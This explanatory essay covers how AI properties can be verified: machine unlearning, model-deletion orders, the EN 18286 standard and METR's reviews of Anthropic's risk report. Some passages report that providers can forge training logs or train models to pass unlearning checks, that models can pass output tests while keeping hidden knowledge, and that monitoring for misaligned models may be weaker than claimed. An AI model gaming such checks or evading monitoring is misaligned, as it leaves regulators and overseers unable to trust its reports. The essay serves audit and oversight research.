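The proof assumes that the examples come independently from one source, that the company can choose the batch size and collect as much data as it likes, and that the inspector tolerates some error. It shows that forgeable data sets exist for any tolerance above zero, but it doesn't show that every company could forge the log of its own model. Thudi and colleagues tried the forgery on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, a random search found replacements that reproduced the saved weights to within about 0.000001.

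In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) questioned whether forged training steps match real ones closely enough to pass inspection. They measured the differences that arise when a training step is honestly repeated, and found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. An inspector who accepted only differences as small as those from honest repetition would catch such forgeries. They also cite Baluta and others, who argue that inspectors should accept no error at all, but they consider this unrealistic when the original hardware and software are no longer available.

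Training logs are therefore better evidence than Thudi and colleagues feared, at least against the forgeries known in 2024. But the inspector needs the complete log and enough computing power to repeat the training steps. If the company forged one step and she repeats a random 1% of the steps, she has a 1% chance of catching the forgery.

The forgery may matter less to the woman than to the inspector, because if other people's posts could have had the same effect on the weights, the model may have learned little that is specific to her. Thudi and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for later research.

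Cryptography could make the procedure easier to audit. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove, without revealing its data or model, that it carried out the unlearning steps. It also defends against two known kinds of forgery. The proof covers only the computation, so the company could still keep a copy of the old model.

### Retraining one part in twenty

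The most dependable way to remove the post's influence from a model is to delete the post and retrain the model from scratch. A method called SISA reduces the retraining needed. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If the post is in only one part, the developer deletes it and retrains only that part's model, on about 5% of the data. The other 19 models were never trained on the post, so none of its influence remains.

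The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If k requests concern randomly chosen parts, the expected share of parts to retrain is

1 − 0.95^k

This is 5% for one request, 64% for 20 requests and more than 99% for 100.

The method has further disadvantages for a large language model. Each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it weaker, and the company has to run all of them to produce an answer. If other people quoted the woman's post, several parts of the data may contain copies. If a model cost €100 million to train, repeating even 5% of the training would cost about €5 million. Developers of large models therefore have strong reasons to prefer approximate methods, whose results they then have to test.

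### Tests that a model can pass without forgetting

A common test is membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. Suppose a test flags 60% of the records a model trained on and 5% of other records, and it does not flag the woman's post. If the inspector previously thought it equally likely that the model had or had not trained on the post, the probability that it had is now

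0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%

The test is more useful for judging an unlearning method across thousands of records than for answering one person's request.

Another kind of test requires a user to add a hidden mark to her photographs before the company collects them. A model trained on the marked photographs learns an unusual reaction. If the reaction remains after the company claims to have unlearned the photographs, the claim is false. People who posted their data years ago, without knowing they should mark it, cannot use this test. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that existing verification schemes always involved changing the samples before training, and that nearly all of them lacked robustness. It proposes a method that does not require changing the samples.

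Providers can also cheat on verification. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, divided existing verification strategies into two types and designed ways for a provider to pass both while keeping the supposedly removed information. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, explains that this is hard to prevent because the provider controls the whole training process, so it can alter the logs or train the final model specifically to pass the check.

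A model can also pass a test without deliberate cheating, if the unlearning method changed only its answers. In November 2026, *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* reported that several tests of a model's output can indicate successful unlearning even when the internal computation that produced the knowledge is intact. Hidden knowledge could return when somebody trains the model further or asks in an unexpected way. The paper proposes examining several stages of the model's internal computation, which makes cheating harder but is impossible for an outsider who can only chat with the model.

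### Orders to delete the whole model

American regulators have sometimes avoided the question of what personal data a model retains by making companies delete the model. In a complaint announced in January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the photo app company Everalbum had kept the pictures of users who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those pictures, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos.

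The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the order covered anything developed "in whole or in part" with the illegally collected data, and gave the company 90 days to comply. Settlements with Weight Watchers and the education company Edmodo included similar terms. In December 2023, the FTC announced a proposed order that also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them.

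For such an order, an inspector only has to establish that the data went into the model, not how much they influenced it. But confirming that no copy of the model remains is difficult. The evidence in the Everalbum case was the company's own compliance report. In April 2026, the facial recognition company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted about three million photos that the dating site OkCupid had given it in 2014. It told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos. As The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes, nobody outside the company knows whether those models survive elsewhere, for example through licences or derived models.

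The FTC may be losing interest in this remedy. Its March 2026 settlement with OkCupid required no deletion, and on the same day Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

Deleting the model is the most complete erasure possible for people whose photos a company collected unlawfully, provided the company does it. This is proportionate when most of the training data were collected unlawfully. But an authority is unlikely to order the deletion of a language model trained on billions of pages because of one forum post.

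### What the woman is likely to get

The company could filter out any chatbot answers that connect her name with depression. Most users would then never see the information. A question that describes her without naming her might still get through. The company also has to keep her name on a list for the filter to work. The EDPB notes that such measures may not reduce the risk from someone with direct access to the model. If the company has published the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

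The Commission's proposed reform would accept filters as a substitute for some erasure. Under the text reproduced by the dentists' association CED (2026), a company that finds sensitive data, such as health data, in a model must remove them. If that would take disproportionate effort, it must instead effectively protect the data from being used to produce outputs or made available to third parties. The Commission's example of disproportionate effort, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is having to re-engineer the model. Removing a post from the weights of a large language model will often require that, so the exception could apply in most cases.

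The company could also leave the post out of future training data. An inspector can verify this with a text search, at least for exact copies. The woman benefits when the next model replaces the current one, but only if the company does not collect the post again from a site that quoted it. Anyone who has downloaded the old model can keep using it.

An opt-out helps most before training, because the post then never enters the model. Many AI companies rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that allows them to use personal data without consent unless people's interests outweigh the company's. The EDPB stresses that people then have a right to object. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission would make this right unconditional for AI development. But to object in time, the woman would have to know that the company was collecting forum posts,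 and an objection after training raises the same problem of erasure.

Finally, the company could document its reasons for considering the model anonymous. It would not delete the woman's data from the model, but she would have some assurance that nobody is likely to obtain it from there. The EDPB expects the documents to show who tested the model, when and how, and what the results were. It also gives particular weight to privacy-preserving training techniques such as differential privacy.

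Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in the woman's post. In the simplest version, for every set S of possible models,

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. If ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier with her post than without it. This comes close to the definition of unlearning, and the company provides it before anyone asks for erasure.

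The guarantee weakens if the information appears in many records. With 50 copies of the post, the factor rises from e^0.1 to e^5, or about 148. More noise would restore the protection but usually makes the model less accurate. An auditor would also have to confirm that the company trained the model this way, because the finished weights do not show how much noise it added.

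## Conformity presumed from a management standard (EN 18286)

EN 18286, the first European standard to gain official recognition under the AI Act, covers a provider's management procedures. An auditor can examine these procedures even when the finished system doesn't show how the provider built it. However, following all of them does not guarantee that the system works well.

### Who writes the details of EU product law

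Since 1985, under what is called the New Approach, EU product laws have usually stated the results a product must achieve and left the technical details to standards bodies. For example, toys for children under three must not have parts small enough to choke on. Under the European standard that sets the test for this, a toy fails if a loose part fits completely inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide.

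The European Commission explained the procedure in its reply to a complaint about AI standards. It requests a standard from one of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, whose experts write the text. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

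Companies do not have to follow such a standard, but those that do gain the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's guide to AI standards, public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity. For example, if a toy passes the cylinder test, its maker does not have to argue about what a child could swallow, and an inspector who still thinks the toy is dangerous has to show why.

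The presumption covers at most what the standard covers, and for EN 18286 it may cover less. The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies describes a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, so far as the standards cover them, but EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Parliament's research service describes the presumption more broadly, as covering the "corresponding requirements and obligations". Even on this reading, an authority would have to presume only that the provider manages its work properly, not that its systems are accurate, robust or well supervised, or that their training data are good.

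### One finished standard

The Commission first requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, as one of several emergency measures, they announced that a draft could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. The drafters would then have to leave comments from the consultation for the next edition. This saves time, but a standard could bring a presumption of conformity even though its drafters already know it has faults.

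CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standards for nearly all the properties discussed so far are still missing, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything."

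On 21 October, according to the European Parliament, all the other requested standards were still under development. These are the main ones, with the numbers that Portail Qualité gave in July:

| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard or draft |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026, recognised |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 |
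| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

The list of major drafts contains none on accuracy or robustness in general, and work on a separate accuracy part began only in August. The draft numbers may also cover different topics in older documents. In slides from the same month, the certification company BSI still used prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18229-1 for logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by October.

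### What an auditor examines

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act. According to the BSI slides *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while an EN 18286 audit examines whether the provider's quality system keeps each of its AI systems in line with the Act, from design to retirement. An EN 18286 auditor therefore needs evidence about each system as well as general company policies.

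Suppose a company sells a program that sorts job applications. The left column of this table follows the contents of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, and the right column gives the evidence that the company might present:

| What the auditor examines | What the company presents |
|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | A list of the legal requirements, with a person responsible for each |
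| Management and staff competence | A signed quality policy and training records |
| Design and development | A written target: the program must agree with recruiters on at least 70% of applications |
| Verification and validation | A signed report showing 74% agreement on 2,000 past applications |
| Data management | Records of where the data came from and how staff removed duplicates |
| Changes and suppliers | A rule that nobody may release an update without repeating the test |
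| Monitoring after the sale | A customer survey every three months |
| Serious incidents | A reporting procedure and an empty log |
| Performance evaluation | Minutes of a yearly review, which found that the program met its target |

The company's reason for its target is an earlier trial in which two of its customers' recruiters agreed with each other on 70% of applications.

The program is nevertheless poor. Recruiters had judged 400 of the 2,000 past applicants suitable. The program selected 120 of those and 240 of the other 1,600, so it agreed with the recruiters on

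120 + (1,600 − 240) = 1,480 applications, or 74%

But it rejected 280 of the 400 suitable people. A program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the recruiters on 1,600 applications, or 80%.

A good auditor might notice this and ask the company to reconsider its target, but if the company defended the target, she would have no minimum figure to enforce. Naderi and colleagues stress that EN 18286 is neither a procedure for assessing a product's conformity nor a risk management system.

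There may not be an outside auditor. Article 43 lets most providers of Annex III systems, including this company, assess themselves. BSI is therefore wrong to say, in one of its slides, that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI in the EU market will need a third-party assessment.

The quality system still has some value. If a programmer's update made the program even worse, repeating the test would probably reveal it before release. An inspector could also see from the records who chose the 70% target and why, so the company could not later claim that nobody had made that decision.

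### How someone could still discover the fault

Because EN 18286 creates no presumption about accuracy, the company would still have to show that its program meets Article 15. A market surveillance authority could demand the 2,000 test cases and calculate within minutes that the program finds only 30% of suitable applicants. But it would first have to pick this company for an inspection, and it would then have to argue that 30% is not "appropriate", although the Act sets no figure.

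A notified body could intervene earlier if the product were, for example, a medical device that needs outside assessment. Naderi and colleagues note that a notified body must run adequate tests itself, as appropriate, if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. Such testing is a much stronger safeguard than an audit of procedures, but the requirement does not apply to the job-application program.

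Customers could also check the program themselves. It rejected 1,640 of the 2,000 applicants, and 280 of those it rejected were suitable. If new applicants are similar, an employer that interviewed 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants would find about 17 suitable ones. The interviews would cost money, but the employer would learn more about the program from them than from a certificate for its maker's quality system.

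A member state that heard of the case could formally object to EN 18286, but it would have to show that the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. One bad program is weak evidence of that, because Article 17 also concerns the provider's procedures.

### Why aviation examines how developers work

Aviation offers a respectable precedent for certifying software through its development process. Regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot confirm such a rate in any practical amount of time. By the rule of three, testers would need

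3 / 0.000000001 = 3 billion hours

without a failure. A thousand computers running day and night would take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered getting round this by having three teams each write their own version of the program, with the aircraft following the majority. If each version failed in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures were independent, two versions would fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. Testers could confirm each version's failure rate in 300,000 hours. But if one in every thousand failures of a version also affected another version, because both teams had misunderstood the same thing, joint failures would occur at least once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Confirming that shared failures are rare enough would again take an impossible amount of testing.

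Aviation authorities therefore do not require a measured failure rate for software. Under the current guidance, DO-178C, developers of the most critical software have to meet 71 objectives. They must write down what the software has to do, trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the code back to the requirements, and show that their tests exercised every decision in the code.

The same reasoning applies to some AI properties. Nobody can try every attack on a language model, so a record of how thoroughly its developer searched for weaknesses is useful evidence. The reasoning does not apply to the job-application program's accuracy, which testing can measure. With 400 suitable applicants in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for the share the program finds runs from about 25% to 35%. Aviation authorities accept evidence about the process where tests are insufficient,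 but they also require the tests that are possible.

DO-178C also ties the process much more closely to the product. An assessor can trace a requirement to particular lines of code and ask what each line is for. A trained neural network has no line for "prefer applicants with relevant experience", only weights that jointly produce a score. After a crash, investigators can also recover the flight data and authorities can change the rules, whereas a wrongly rejected job application is rarely investigated.

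Even in aviation, a developer can follow a thorough process and still build an unsafe system. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. The software worked as specified, but its designers had let it rely on a single sensor at a time. After faulty readings, two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

### What reviewers could learn from Anthropic's documents

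In its published August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

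Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

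Expert readers can therefore learn a good deal from documents. METR's reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and could accept the conclusion while rejecting some of the reasons for it. But someone who sees only the report cannot tell whether the company left out a worrying test result. Neither can an auditor who compares a provider's documents with a list of clauses, and unlike METR, she does not have to decide whether the product is safe.

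Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR states that it did not change its conclusions during the publication process. A favourable review is still weaker evidence if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one, because the public would see only the reviews the company allowed.

Anthropic gave METR much wider access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. The access included extensive non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them does not show how much the wider access mattered.

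### Who should decide what "appropriate" means

Defenders of open-ended duties can point out that such duties are common in law. Drivers must take reasonable care, but no statute sets the right following distance for every kind of fog. Courts decide when a case arises, and insurers and drivers learn from the results. Colorado's repealed AI law also relied on reasonable care. On this view, a fixed number might do harm, because companies would aim just above it. A number that suits a melanoma program could also be absurd for one that sorts job applications.

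This works for driving because accident victims know they have been hit. Courts will clarify what "appropriate accuracy" means much more slowly if few rejected applicants suspect the software. Meanwhile, the provider has to decide for itself what the term requires before selling the system.

The Council resolution that launched the New Approach in May 1985 called for essential requirements precise enough for certifiers to assess products even without standards. An inspector could apply the rule about choking hazards without the cylinder, though less consistently, but she could not apply the Act's requirement of "appropriate accuracy" without first choosing a metric and a minimum. The Act leaves these choices to the standards bodies, and the only standard they have finished leaves them to the provider.

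Legislators could hardly have set a figure for every use of AI in one law, but they could have required separate rules for the most dangerous uses or delayed each requirement until someone had defined a test for it. The 2026 amendment instead postponed the high-risk requirements to fixed dates, so those requirements could still take effect before the standards are ready.

Other critics object to private bodies making these decisions at all. They argue that engineers can reasonably choose the width of a cylinder, but that how much more often a hiring program may wrongly reject women than men is a political question about people's rights. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 requires providers to address risks to fundamental rights, but its annex on consulting affected people and estimating the effects on them is only "informative", so providers may ignore it.

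In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. It relied on the 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

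The European Commission had already defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which cites a code of conduct that participants hear about at the start of each meeting. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described standardisation as private, market-driven and consensus-based. It said it monitors the work closely and had registered seven officials as observers on the AI committee. Yet its digital department had told the campaigners that it did not receive agendas or minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

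The Court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards. In her April 2026 letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the ruling left open whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised this request two days later.

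Published minutes could show who argued for a lower threshold and which company employed them, though not whether a hiring program is fair. The Commission has also proposed a new standardisation law, which includes new rules on transparency and inclusiveness, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.
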